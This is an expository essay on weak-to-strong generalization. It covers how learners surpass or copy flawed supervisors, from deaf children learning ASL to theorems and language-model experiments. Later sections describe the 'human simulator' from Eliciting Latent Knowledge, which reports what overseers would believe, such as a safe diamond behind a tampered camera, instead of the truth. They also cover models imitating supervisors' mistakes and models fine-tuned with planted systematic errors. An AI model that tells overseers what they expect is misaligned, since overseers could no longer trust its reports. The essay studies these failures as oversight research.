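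Children sometimes have to learn a language from people who speak or sign it imperfectly. *When learners surpass their models* (Singleton and Newport, 2004) describes Simon, a deaf boy who learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his deaf parents. Both parents had learned ASL after the age of 15 and, like other late learners, made many inconsistent mistakes. When Simon was 7, Singleton and Newport tested how well he produced ASL morphemes, the meaningful parts that make up a sign, and compared him with his parents and with eight children of native signers.

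Newport (2016) reports in *Statistical language learning* that Simon's parents produced the morphemes in Singleton and Newport's comparison correctly about 70–75% of the time, while Simon did so almost 90% of the time. He did as well as the children of native signers on most types of morpheme.

He fell short on handshapes, which represent the objects involved in a movement. His parents were especially poor at these. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, a mathematical paper that borrows the earlier title, give some of the figures:

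| Form | How often each parent used it | How often Simon used it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct handshapes for secondary objects | 43% and 37% | 59% |
| Correct sign for a plane | 44% and 11% | 67% |
| One particular wrong handshape for a vehicle | 67% and 47% | 73% |

The parents' most common handshape for vehicles was wrong, and Simon used it even more consistently than they did. With planes, the parents were right 28% of the time on average, and Simon was right 67% of the time. Mandelshtam and Komarova explain both results by supposing that a learner strengthens whichever form it meets most often. The correct sign for a plane could be the most common at 28% if the parents used several wrong versions, each less often.

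In their model, the learner divides L points between two competing forms and uses each form in proportion to its points. Every time the source uses a form, that form gains a point from the other, unless it already has all of them. Suppose the source uses one form with probability ν, which is above one half, and let λ = ν/(1 − ν). In the long run, the learner uses that form with average probability

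P = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1)/(λ<sup>L+1</sup> − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)]

For any L above 1, P is greater than ν and approaches 1 as L grows. With L = 10, for example, a form that the source uses 70% of the time rises to about 93%, and one it uses 57% of the time rises to about 74%. The parents' average for the wrong vehicle handshape was 57% and Simon's figure was 73%, but this match is weak evidence for the model because L = 10 is an arbitrary choice. The formula does not depend on which form is correct, so it strengthens a leading mistake as much as a leading correct form.

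Other factors may have contributed to Simon's difficulty with handshapes. Mandelshtam and Komarova point out that less consistent input also slows learning in their model, so Simon may still have been catching up at age 7. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, note that even children with native-signing parents learn this part of ASL late. Simon's scores alone cannot separate these explanations.

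A single case can show that it is possible for a learner to surpass its only teachers without seeing better examples. The vehicle handshape helps rule out a hidden source, since a child who was also learning from a fluent signer would probably have picked up the standard form. Other children have done something similar. *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (Austin, Schuler and colleagues, 2021) cites Ross's study of Sarah, whose hearing mother was her only source of ASL. The mother produced the required motion morphemes only about 15% of the time, and her other attempts varied widely. At age 10, Sarah produced the morphemes consistently 76% of the time.

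These cases do not show how common such improvement is. They also do not show whether a mistake disappears because it is rare or because it is inconsistent, since many of the parents' mistakes were both.

### Consistency and frequency

Experiments with invented languages can separate scattered mistakes from shared ones. Austin and colleagues taught a small language to 28 children aged 5 and 6 and to 17 adults. One of two meaningless words, "ka" or "po", followed each noun and worked like "the" or "a". One word followed 67% of nouns and the other 33%. In the inconsistent version, nothing predicted which word would appear. In the consistent version, each noun always took the same one.

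Adults closely reproduced the proportions in both versions. Children who learned the inconsistent version used the more common word 86% of the time, although they had heard it 67% of the time. Children who learned the consistent version used it 67% of the time, and by the last day they put the rarer word after the right nouns 81% of the time. The rarer word was equally rare in both versions, so rarity alone cannot explain why children used it less in the inconsistent one.

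Adults also discard inconsistent forms if the forms are scattered enough. In Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, adults learned a language in which the main word for each class of noun appeared 60% of the time. When sixteen other words shared the remaining 40% unpredictably, adults used the main word almost 90% of the time. Another group of adults learned most of the sixteen words correctly when the words were just as rare but each belonged to one particular noun.

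These results support the idea that consistency matters more than frequency. A learner can pick up a rare mistake if it always occurs in the same context. But two further experiments by Austin and colleagues show that frequency relative to the alternatives matters too. When children heard one word 40% of the time and its only rival 60% of the time, they used the 40% word about a quarter of the time. When a 40% word had one rival at 20% and ten at 4% each, children used it 81% of the time. A learner can therefore still pick up an inconsistent mistake if it is the most common answer in its context, as the wrong vehicle handshape was. The groups were small (14 and 11 young children), but the difference is large.

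Learners can make a language more regular without correcting it. In the 2009 study, 19 of the 22 children who received inconsistent input settled on a consistent pattern, but only 8 always used the main word. Another 8 never used such words, perhaps because their vocabulary lessons had presented nouns alone. The other 3 followed patterns of their own. One child, for example, used the main word after objects but never after subjects. Austin and colleagues used an easier language, and in their first experiment 11 of the 15 children with inconsistent input settled on the more common word.

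Whether scattered mistakes get filtered out depends on the learner as well as the input. Austin and colleagues found that 7- and 8-year-olds behaved much more like adults than like 5- and 6-year-olds. They suggest that younger children may have less memory for competing forms or find it harder to hold back the dominant one. If so, young children filter out scattered mistakes partly because of their limitations, which makes them a poor model of a learner that succeeds because it is more capable than its supervisor.

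A closer parallel is in how a learner chooses its answers. A language model that fits labels, 30% of which were flipped at random, learns to give the right answer a probability of about 70%. If it always picks the more probable answer, the flips cancel out, much as they do for young children. If it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, it reproduces the 30% error rate, as adults tend to. The same choice matters for a chess model trained on the games of weak players.

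Language also differs from most subjects in which people supervise AI systems. A sign's form becomes standard because fluent signers use it consistently, so a child who makes the parents' signing more regular will often move closer to the standard. Physics has no such link between regularity and truth. If most raters mark down solutions that use energy to solve ramp problems, a learner that makes their judgements more regular will mark down such solutions every time.

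## How the learner's representation decides which errors get through

A learner can copy only the mistakes that its representation allows it to reproduce. In the SciQ experiment by Burns and colleagues, the learner had all of the supervisor's features and copied many of the supervisor's mistakes. Theorists have since worked out how the outcome depends on each party's features. Most of their results concern a simplified learner that predicts numerical labels from a fixed set of features, and follow from one geometrical picture.

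### Projecting the labels onto what the learner can express

Suppose the correct answers and the supervisor's labels are all numbers, such as quality scores. We can then treat a full set of answers, one for each problem, as a point in a space with many dimensions. If we define the squared distance between two points as the average squared difference between their answers, the squared distance from the truth to the supervisor's labels is the supervisor's mean squared error.

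A learner that adds up weighted features can reach only some of these points. The points it can reach form a flat surface, like the floor of a room, and the supervisor's labels usually lie above it. Least-squares training projects the labels onto the floor, moving the learner to the closest point, which is directly below them. This removes the part of the supervisor's error that points straight up from the floor but keeps the part that runs along it.

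For example, suppose the truth is a deep feature d, such as whether a physics solution applies the right principle. The supervisor's label is d + 2s + z, where s is a surface feature, such as whether the problem involves a ramp, and z is an irrelevant feature, such as the length of the solution. For simplicity, each feature has an average square of 1, and the average product of any two is 0. The supervisor's average squared error is then 2² + 1² = 5. The misfit in the table is the average squared difference between the learner's answers and the supervisor's labels.

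| Features the learner can express | Answers after training | Misfit | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| d and s | d + 2s | 1 | 4 |
| d and z | d + z | 4 | 1 |
| d only | d | 5 | 0 |
| d, s and z | d + 2s + z | 0 | 5 |
| s and z | 2s + z | 1 | 6 |

The learner that can express only d does best, because it cannot copy the supervisor's mistakes. The first learner copies the whole surface error. It resembles an expert who knows the right principle but also notices ramps. Many real experts are like this. Surface similarity still affected the physicists studied by Hardiman and colleagues, and people with scientific training seem to keep some of their early intuitions. A richer representation therefore does not by itself remove surface errors. In this model, once the learner can express the truth, an extra feature can only raise its error or leave it the same.

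### Why the gain is at least the misfit

In the first four rows of the table, the learner's error and the misfit add up to 5, the supervisor's error. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version of this. Let t be the truth, w the supervisor's labels and p the point that the learner reaches. Their result is

|p − t|² ≤ |w − t|² − |w − p|²

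The learner's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The proof needs the learner's reachable points to form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two of them is also reachable. It also needs t to be reachable. The learner could then move a small fraction λ of the way from p towards t. Writing ⟨a, b⟩ for the average product of a and b, the squared distance from the labels to this new point is

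|w − p|² − 2λ⟨w − p, t − p⟩ + λ²|t − p|²

No reachable point is closer to the labels than p, so this cannot be smaller than |w − p|². When λ is very small, the last term hardly matters, so ⟨w − p, t − p⟩ cannot be positive. Geometrically, the angle at p is at least a right angle. The identity

|w − t|² = |w − p|² + |t − p|² − 2⟨w − p, t − p⟩

then gives the result. If the reachable points form a flat surface without edges, the angle is exactly a right angle and the result is Pythagoras' theorem.

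The result therefore holds for squared error when the set of answers the learner can reach is convex and contains the truth. The learner must also find the closest point across all problems, not just in a sample. Developers meet the convexity condition when they freeze a network and train only its last linear layer. The supervisor's mistakes can follow any pattern. A second theorem covers learners that cannot express the truth exactly and that train on a finite sample, but its guarantee is weaker. If the truth lies at a squared distance ε from the nearest reachable point and the learner sees n labels, the guarantee weakens by terms that shrink slowly, in proportion to √ε and n<sup>−1/4</sup>.

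The last row of the table shows why the learner must be able to express the truth. That learner has a misfit of 1 because it cannot express d, the part that the supervisor got right. Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal when they swapped the roles and trained a shallow network on the labels of a deep one, where the misfit matched the amount by which the learner was worse than its supervisor. The reversal also occurred without a swap when they gave both networks very little pretraining data, because the simpler network then learned the better representation. They conclude that the quality of a model's representation should determine whether it counts as weak or strong.

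In their main simulations, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They also trained MolBERT, a language model for molecules, to predict properties such as solubility, using the predictions of much smaller models as labels. On one dataset they compared eight learners, each with a different supervisor. The learner with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and its misfit also had the smallest error, so this difference was useful for choosing among them. But each learner's error was 3% to 19% higher than its own difference, which the basic theorem does not allow. MolBERT probably could not express these properties perfectly, or had too few examples.

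### Equally accurate supervisors with different effects

For a learner that projects, Li and Cai give an exact formula. They split the supervisor's error e into Pe, the part that the learner can express, and Qe, the part that it cannot:

supervisor's error = |Pe|² + |Qe|²

learner's error = |Pe|² + A

Here A is the error the learner would have if it were trained on correct labels. Training replaces |Qe|² with A, so the learner beats its supervisor exactly when |Qe|² is larger than A. New features lower A if they help express the truth, and they raise |Pe|² if they help express the supervisor's mistakes. Many features do both, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether a more capable learner will inherit more or less of its supervisor's error.

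Li and Cai compare two situations with the same learner and the same truth, with A equal to 2. In both, the supervisor's average squared error is 5, split into components of 4 and 1. In the first, the learner can express only the smaller component, so its error is 1 + 2 = 3. In the second, it can express only the larger one, so its error is 4 + 2 = 6. The learner does better than one supervisor and worse than the other, although both supervisors are equally accurate.

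Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. Suppose a learner can express d and s, and one supervisor errs by 3z and another by s. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, but the learner does better with the first supervisor because it cannot express z and so filters out that error, whereas it copies the error in s. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the learner was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. All their experiments use artificial data and do not establish how often real supervisors differ in this way.

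### Why unlabelled problems may not reveal whom to trust

Anyone can measure the misfit without knowing the correct answers, so it might seem possible to choose supervisors in this way. Li and Cai show why this can fail. In the notation used above, the learner's gain over its supervisor is

|w|² − |p|² − 2⟨t, w − p⟩

The first two terms depend only on the supervisor's labels and the learner's answers. The third depends on how the truth relates to the part of the labels that the learner did not reproduce. If the learner can express the truth, the third term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise, the third term can increase the gain or turn it into a loss.

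The proof uses an example with three independent features a, b and c, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The learner can express a and b but not c. The first supervisor gives the labels 2a + b + c, and the second gives −2a + b − c. The truth is either a/2 + c or −a/2 − c. The problems, labels and trained learners are identical in both cases, so no amount of this data can show which is true. If the truth is a/2 + c, the first supervisor has a squared error of 3.25, and the learner trained on its labels has a higher error of 4.25. If the truth is −a/2 − c, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the learner's is lower, at 8.25. The best mixture of the two supervisors gives the first a weight of 5/8 in the former case and 3/8 in the latter.

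A developer who already knew that the first supervisor was better than chance could rule out the second case, because in that case the supervisor's labels are worse than chance. But this knowledge is information about the correct answers, which unlabelled problems do not provide.

A fairly small number of correct labels can fill the gap. Suppose that a developer has m supervisors and n correct labels, and wants to decide how much weight to give each supervisor. Li and Cai describe a method whose expected excess error, compared with the best possible weights, is at most

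v² × (m − 1)/n

where v² is an upper limit on the expected square of a correct label. With five supervisors, a v² of 1 and 400 correct labels, this is 0.01. They also prove that, without further information about the supervisors, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The cost depends on the number of supervisors rather than on the size of the learner's representation. Deciding whether training on a supervisor helps at all takes a number of labels proportional to 1/γ², where γ is the size of the gain or loss, so a difference half as large takes four times as many labels.

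These figures assume that the correct labels cover the problems that matter. If a type of problem makes up one in a thousand, a random sample of 400 labels will contain no examples of it about two-thirds of the time. Random checks might therefore do little to expose a supervisor's mistakes on rare problems, even when those mistakes are serious.

### Errors that come from missing features

Charikar and colleagues allow the supervisor's errors to come from anywhere. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the supervisor learned the task from correct answers but with features that could not fully express it. Let y be the correct answers, P<sub>w</sub> the projection onto the supervisor's features and P<sub>s</sub> the projection onto the learner's. The supervisor's labels are then roughly P<sub>w</sub>y. A learner trained on correct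 answers would give P<sub>s</sub>y, and one trained on the supervisor's labels gives P<sub>s</sub>P<sub>w</sub>y. The difference between the two is

P<sub>s</sub>(I − P<sub>w</sub>)y

where (I − P<sub>w</sub>)y is the part of the truth that the supervisor could not learn. The learner falls short on whatever the supervisor missed and the learner itself could have expressed.

The code reviewer who has never heard of timing attacks is an example of this. A learner that can detect timing leaks and is trained to predict this reviewer's ratings will learn from the labels to treat leaks as irrelevant to quality.

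The formula also implies that a learner with all of the supervisor's features and some new ones will copy every mistake, because it can match the labels exactly (P<sub>s</sub>P<sub>w</sub>y = P<sub>w</sub>y). In this theory, an expert who draws all of a novice's distinctions and many others does no better than the novice after training on the novice's labels. The learner can improve on the supervisor only if the supervisor relies on something that the learner's features do not capture.

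Xue and colleagues work through an example in which this happens. The supervisor has one useful feature, √0.6·y + √0.4·ζ, which mixes the truth y with unrelated noise ζ, much like a surface feature that usually matches the underlying principle. The supervisor's best labels are about 0.6y + 0.49ζ, with a squared error of 0.40. The learner has a feature for y but none for ζ, so it predicts 0.6y, with an error of 0.16. This removes the mistakes due to noise, but the learner's predictions are still too close to the average, as the supervisor's were. If the learner also had a feature for ζ, it would copy the labels and have the same error as the supervisor, 0.40.

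The learner in this example also has a great many random features, which let it match the training labels almost perfectly. These features do not affect its answers to new problems, so its error there still falls to 0.16. To tell whether a learner has inherited its supervisor's mistakes, researchers therefore have to compare the two on new problems rather than on the training examples.

Xue and colleagues turned the formula into a measure that needs no labels. It estimates how much the learner's features can express of what the supervisor's features miss, and a lower value should mean a better learner. They tested it on eight datasets, with 150 small molecular models as supervisors in one experiment and 52 language models in the others. For a given learner, the measure correlated strongly with the learner's error across different supervisors. This held even when they retrained a whole language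 model, which the theory does not cover, and the measure often predicted results better than the supervisor's size did. But it has four adjustable settings, and for whole language models it relies on a rough rule for what counts as a feature. The supervisors had also learned from correct answers, whereas many human misconceptions arise in other ways.

### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies labels that are either right or wrong and does not assume a linear learner. Instead of projection, it uses neighbours, which are examples that the learner tends to treat alike, such as two paraphrases of the same film review. If a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner cannot copy the mistake without also getting some of the neighbours wrong. It therefore disagrees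 with fewer labels overall if it corrects the mistake.

Let α be the share of labels that are wrong, and let c measure how widely the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones. For a learner that always gives neighbours the same answer, and under some further conditions, Lang and colleagues prove that

learner's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

This limit can be well below α, the supervisor's own error rate, when c is large enough, but it is no better than the sum of the two error rates when c is close to zero.

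To test this, they used a crude rule as the supervisor. It labeled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. A learner that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly by giving weight to those two words and no others. They instead trained a linear classifier on the features of SentenceBERT, a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The table shows the results for the reviews that the rule labeled, and the learner's error is from the worst of five runs.

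| Reviews | Measured c | Rule's error | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The learner corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference from the values of c. The result comes from only one rule and one dataset, and Lang and colleagues could only approximate c because calculating it exactly takes too much computation.

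Their account suggests how a difference in kind could help a learner. Suppose a supervisor wrongly rejects energy solutions to ramp problems but accepts them for spring problems. A learner that groups problems by surface features would place the rejected solutions together, so the mistake would look like a consistent rule. A learner that groups problems by principle, much as most of the experts in the 1981 sorting study did, would place the rejected solutions among correctly labelled spring solutions, which would make the mistake harder to copy. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used physics problems. It also assumes that the learner has difficulty separating ramps from springs, which may not be true of an expert who notices both surface features and principles.

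### Strong features and early stopping

Real learners pick up some features much more readily than others, a difference that projection ignores. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights, can model this. If a learner encodes a feature with strength μ and the penalty is λ, the learner absorbs a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of that feature's contribution to the labels.

If a learner has a strength of 9 for d, 0.25 for s and 0 for z, then training it on the earlier labels d + 2s + z with a penalty of 1 leads it to answer 0.9d + 0.4s. Its squared error is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, compared with 4 under projection for a learner that could express d and s. An expert who can see surface features but gives them little importance may therefore avoid most of the surface error, but this depends on the penalty. If the penalty falls to 0.01, the learner learns 96% of the surface error and its squared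 error rises to about 3.7. Longer training has a similar effect to a smaller penalty, because the learner picks up strong features first and weak ones later.

Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse penalties of this kind in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their first model, both parties have the same features and learn by ordinary ridge regression. The learner can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small, in which case the learner's own penalty makes up for it. In their second model, pretraining has given the learner a strong feature relevant to the task, and the learner can beat even a supervisor with the ideal penalty.

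These models assume that features stay fixed during training. Burns and colleagues found larger gains when they updated a model's features than when they trained only a final linear layer, so the linear theory leaves out something important. It also leaves out what a pretrained model has already learned about the answers. The basic linear learner starts with useful features but no information about how to combine them, so if the labels don't depend on a feature, the learner's predictions won't either.

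Moniri and Hassani's third model addresses both points. The correct answer is the sum of an easy part and a hard part. They compare this to holding a conversation in a new language, which takes that language's vocabulary and grammar as well as logical reasoning, a skill that is harder to acquire but useful in many tasks. The supervisor, trained from random weights on correct answers, learns only the easy part. The learner already has the hard part from pretraining. After one training step on the supervisor's labels, it has learned the easy part and kept the hard one.

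Projection would predict a worse result, because the supervisor's labels contain nothing about the hard part and a learner that fitted them fully would give it no weight. The learner keeps what it knew because training stops early, and Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make it forget. By the same reasoning, a model that had learned about timing attacks in pretraining might keep that knowledge through brief training on the code reviewer's ratings but lose it in longer training. The theorem covers a single training step in a two-layer network. It shows that the network's weights still reflect both parts, but not that its answers become more accurate. Still, it gives a precise version of the explanation Burns and colleagues proposed, in which the supervisor draws out an ability the learner already has.

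### Similar and different errors among language models

Most of these results suggest that a learner should gain more when its supervisor makes different mistakes from its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this on language models. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right, so the team needed a measure that corrects for accuracy. Their measure, called CAPA, is

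κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means the models always agree. Unlike earlier measures, CAPA does not count two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as agreement. It also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

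The team paired four small models with three larger ones and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Learners improved more over their starting accuracy when their supervisors made different mistakes (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). The correlation fell to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and learner, so much of the original relationship reflected how much better the supervisor initially was at the task. The supervisors had already trained on each task, and on average they started more accurate than the learners (79.2% compared with 75.1%). After training, the learners reached 82.5%.

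To see which mistakes the learners inherited, Goel and colleagues also trained copies of the larger models on ground truth and picked out the questions that these copies got right and the supervisors got wrong. The learners answered 71.9% of these correctly, so they inherited the supervisor's mistake on roughly a quarter of the questions they were able to answer. On questions where only the supervisor was right, the learners were correct 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues see this as evidence that learners also acquire new knowledge from their supervisors, although two copies of the same model can also differ by chance.

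Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A supervisor is likely to accept wrong answers that it would also have given, and a learner that shares its mistakes will produce many of them.

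This may become a larger problem as models improve. Across 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may have changed since. The results are also correlational, because nobody has yet found a way to make one model's mistakes less similar to another's without changing the first model's abilities.

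### Whether a stronger learner eventually copies everything

The theory gives a reason to doubt that correction will continue as the gap between supervisor and learner grows. A learner filters out only the mistakes that it cannot reproduce or learns to reproduce slowly. A more capable learner can express more patterns, including those in its supervisor's mistakes. With enough capability, labels and training, it should be able to predict the labels better by modelling the supervisor than by giving the right answers. On this argument, correction happens in a middle range, where the learner knows the subject better than its supervisor but cannot yet imitate the supervisor accurately.

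That range could be wide. Imitating someone's mistakes can take more ability than solving the problems correctly, especially if the mistakes depend on a mix of half-remembered rules. Developers also stop training long before the learner has fitted every label, and they could limit the total influence of a supervisor's labels so that each new one counts for less. These measures slow imitation but don't remove the incentive for it, because the learner still fits the labels better whenever it reproduces a predictable mistake.

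## When the learner predicts the supervisor instead of the right answer

A supervisor's labels can be explained in at least two ways, as the right answers with some mistakes or as whatever the supervisor would say. On new problems, a learner that aims for the right answer will correct the supervisor where it can, while a learner that predicts the supervisor will repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Both give the same answers where the supervisor is right, so the labels distinguish between them only where the supervisor is wrong, and there the learner that predicts the supervisor fits the labels better.

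How much they favour it depends on whether the mistakes follow a rule. Suppose a physics student marks 1,000 solutions and gets 100 wrong, always by rejecting a correct solution that uses energy on a ramp problem. A learner that knows the right marks but treats the mistakes as random can do no better than give each label a 90% chance of being right. If a share α of the labels is wrong, the average cost of predicting a label in this way, in bits, is

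−α log<sub>2</sub> α − (1 − α) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, this is 0.47 bits per label, or 469 bits for all 1,000. A learner that also knows the student's rule can predict every label without using any more bits. In a Bayesian comparison, it scores higher if describing the rule takes fewer than 469 bits, and a learner that already has the concepts of ramps and energy needs far fewer. If the 100 mistakes were random, the learner would need about 464 bits to list them, and the list would not help it predict the label on the next solution.

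The advantage of predicting the supervisor grows with the number of labels from the same student. Neural networks do not make this comparison exactly, so the figures indicate only the direction in which training pushes them.

### The human simulator problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose forecast looks good. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast the video correctly, but the people watching cannot see it. The researchers therefore want to train another component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond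 is still there.

They consider training the reporter on simple situations in which people are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well at this. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the vault into human terms. A human simulator works out what people would conclude from what they can see. If a thief later takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false image, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

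Any human mistake in the training labels favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. With perfect labels the two reporters do equally well, and the outcome depends on which kind of solution training tends to find. Christiano and colleagues focus on this second case because they see many promising ways to reduce or tolerate mistakes. For example, developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative. This would do little about the code reviewer who is confident because they have never heard of timing attacks.

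The tolerable error rate may also be low. If training naturally favours the direct translator and needs 10,000 labels to learn it, they estimate that an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be safe. By comparison, the physicists who contributed to *TheoPhysEval* made errors in several of their own 50 solutions.

One of their examples suggests that training can produce the human simulator even when the labels are perfect. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or decay. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, which grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator has to store only people's rules of thumb about how objects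 behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler, and training that favours simple solutions may produce it.

This suggests a disadvantage of differences in kind that the linear theory leaves out. In that theory, a learner benefits from having different features from its supervisor because it cannot express some of the supervisor's mistakes. The linear learner also cannot model the supervisor, but a language model can. The further the language model's representation is from the supervisor's, the harder it is to translate between them, and the greater the advantage of simulating the supervisor instead. This is an inference from the example. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work in every conceivable case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible failure, and they do not estimate how likely that failure is.

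### Imitation in the experiments of Burns and colleagues

Burns and colleagues looked for imitation by measuring how often the learner and supervisor gave the same answer. On two-choice questions, this agreement rate and the two accuracies are enough to work out how many of the supervisor's mistakes the learner kept, which PGR doesn't show. In the earlier example of a 60% supervisor and a 70% learner, agreement would be 90% if the learner had kept 30 of the supervisor's mistakes and 60% if it had kept 15. Agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy exactly when the supervisor also made more than half of the learner's mistakes.

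Learners that were simply trained on their supervisors' labels often agreed with the supervisors, in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. This was true for the language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and for models of every size. The researchers concluded that the learners were imitating some of their supervisors' mistakes. High agreement alone does not prove this, because the same questions may be hard for both a large model and a small one.

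The change in accuracy during training is better evidence. When the learner was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end of its first pass through the training data. Models usually overfit by memorising examples they have seen repeatedly. These learners had not seen any example twice, so they were probably learning a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes and applying it to new questions.

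To measure the damage, the team tested each learner against the correct answers during training and picked its best checkpoint. PGR at that checkpoint was higher than at the end of training, by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 in reward modelling. A developer without the correct answers could not pick the checkpoint this way. On the language tasks, picking it by agreement with the supervisor's labels on other examples gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

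But larger learners copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This goes against the argument that more capable learners will eventually copy everything, since the larger models had more capacity to reproduce a pattern and the team trained them without stopping early. However, larger models can also answer more questions correctly to begin with, which would reduce shared mistakes even if they imitated just as much. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. In terms of the marking example, a small model's mistakes may follow no short rule, so describing them would take more information than it saves.

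One experiment made imitation easy by putting the supervisor's label in the prompt. The team added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every prompt and then asked the learner what it thought, so it could match the supervisor by repeating a word. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 for the original tasks. Since the tasks and models were otherwise the same, the result suggests that the learners' earlier success depended on imitation being hard. This case is extreme because real learners do not see a rater's verdict before answering, but a learner that can predict the verdict accurately is in nearly the same position.

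### Why people may be easier to imitate than small models

Language models train on a great deal of human writing, including human mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, so they warn that their results may be too favourable. Christiano and colleagues point out that the vault's predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway, and the reporter could reuse it. Similarly, a learner that already has a detailed model of how beginners reason about ramps might not have to work out the physics student's marking rule from scratch. It would need only enough labels to identify the student as a beginner.

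With enough data, language models can predict people well. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did, and it also predicted choices in altered tasks and new domains. Chess models can similarly predict the mistakes of players at a given level, as the next section describes. But Centaur needed a very large collection of human choices, and choices in a laboratory are not judgements of expert work. A model can also beat earlier cognitive models and still get many individual choices wrong.

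A model that can predict human mistakes will not necessarily repeat them. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of questions about subjects on which people commonly hold misconceptions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had the pretrained model Llama 3.1 70B classify proposed answers to these questions as true or false. On this and two other tests, prompting alone often did no better than guessing. The model scored 92.0% on TruthfulQA after fine-tuning on correct labels, and 81.9% after fine-tuning on labels from another model, GPT-4o. It could evidently learn to tell most misconceptions from facts, but flawed labels kept some of that ability from showing in its answers.

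The team also trained the model without outside labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, and rules out simple contradictions such as marking two different answers to the same question as true. This gave an accuracy of 90.9%. Popular misconceptions are also fairly predictable from one another, so the search could have settled on what most people believe. It mostly settled on the truth, probably because the truth was the more prominent pattern in this model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues could not check whether Llama's pretraining data included the test questions, which might also explain the result.

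The method does not find patterns that matter only to the supervisor. In one experiment, the team defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing.

Centaur is also based on Llama 3.1 70B, according to the technology news site heise online. Developers can therefore train the same pretrained model either to predict people's behavior or to separate facts from misconceptions, and its knowledge of human mistakes does not determine which it will do.

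### Models with planted mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to do both. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. When the prompt contained the name Alice, training rewarded the correct answer. When it contained the name Bob, training rewarded a systematic mistake, in many cases one based on a surface feature:

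- Bob takes a review to be positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.
- Bob accepts an answer to a science question if it appears in the accompanying passage.
- Bob places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

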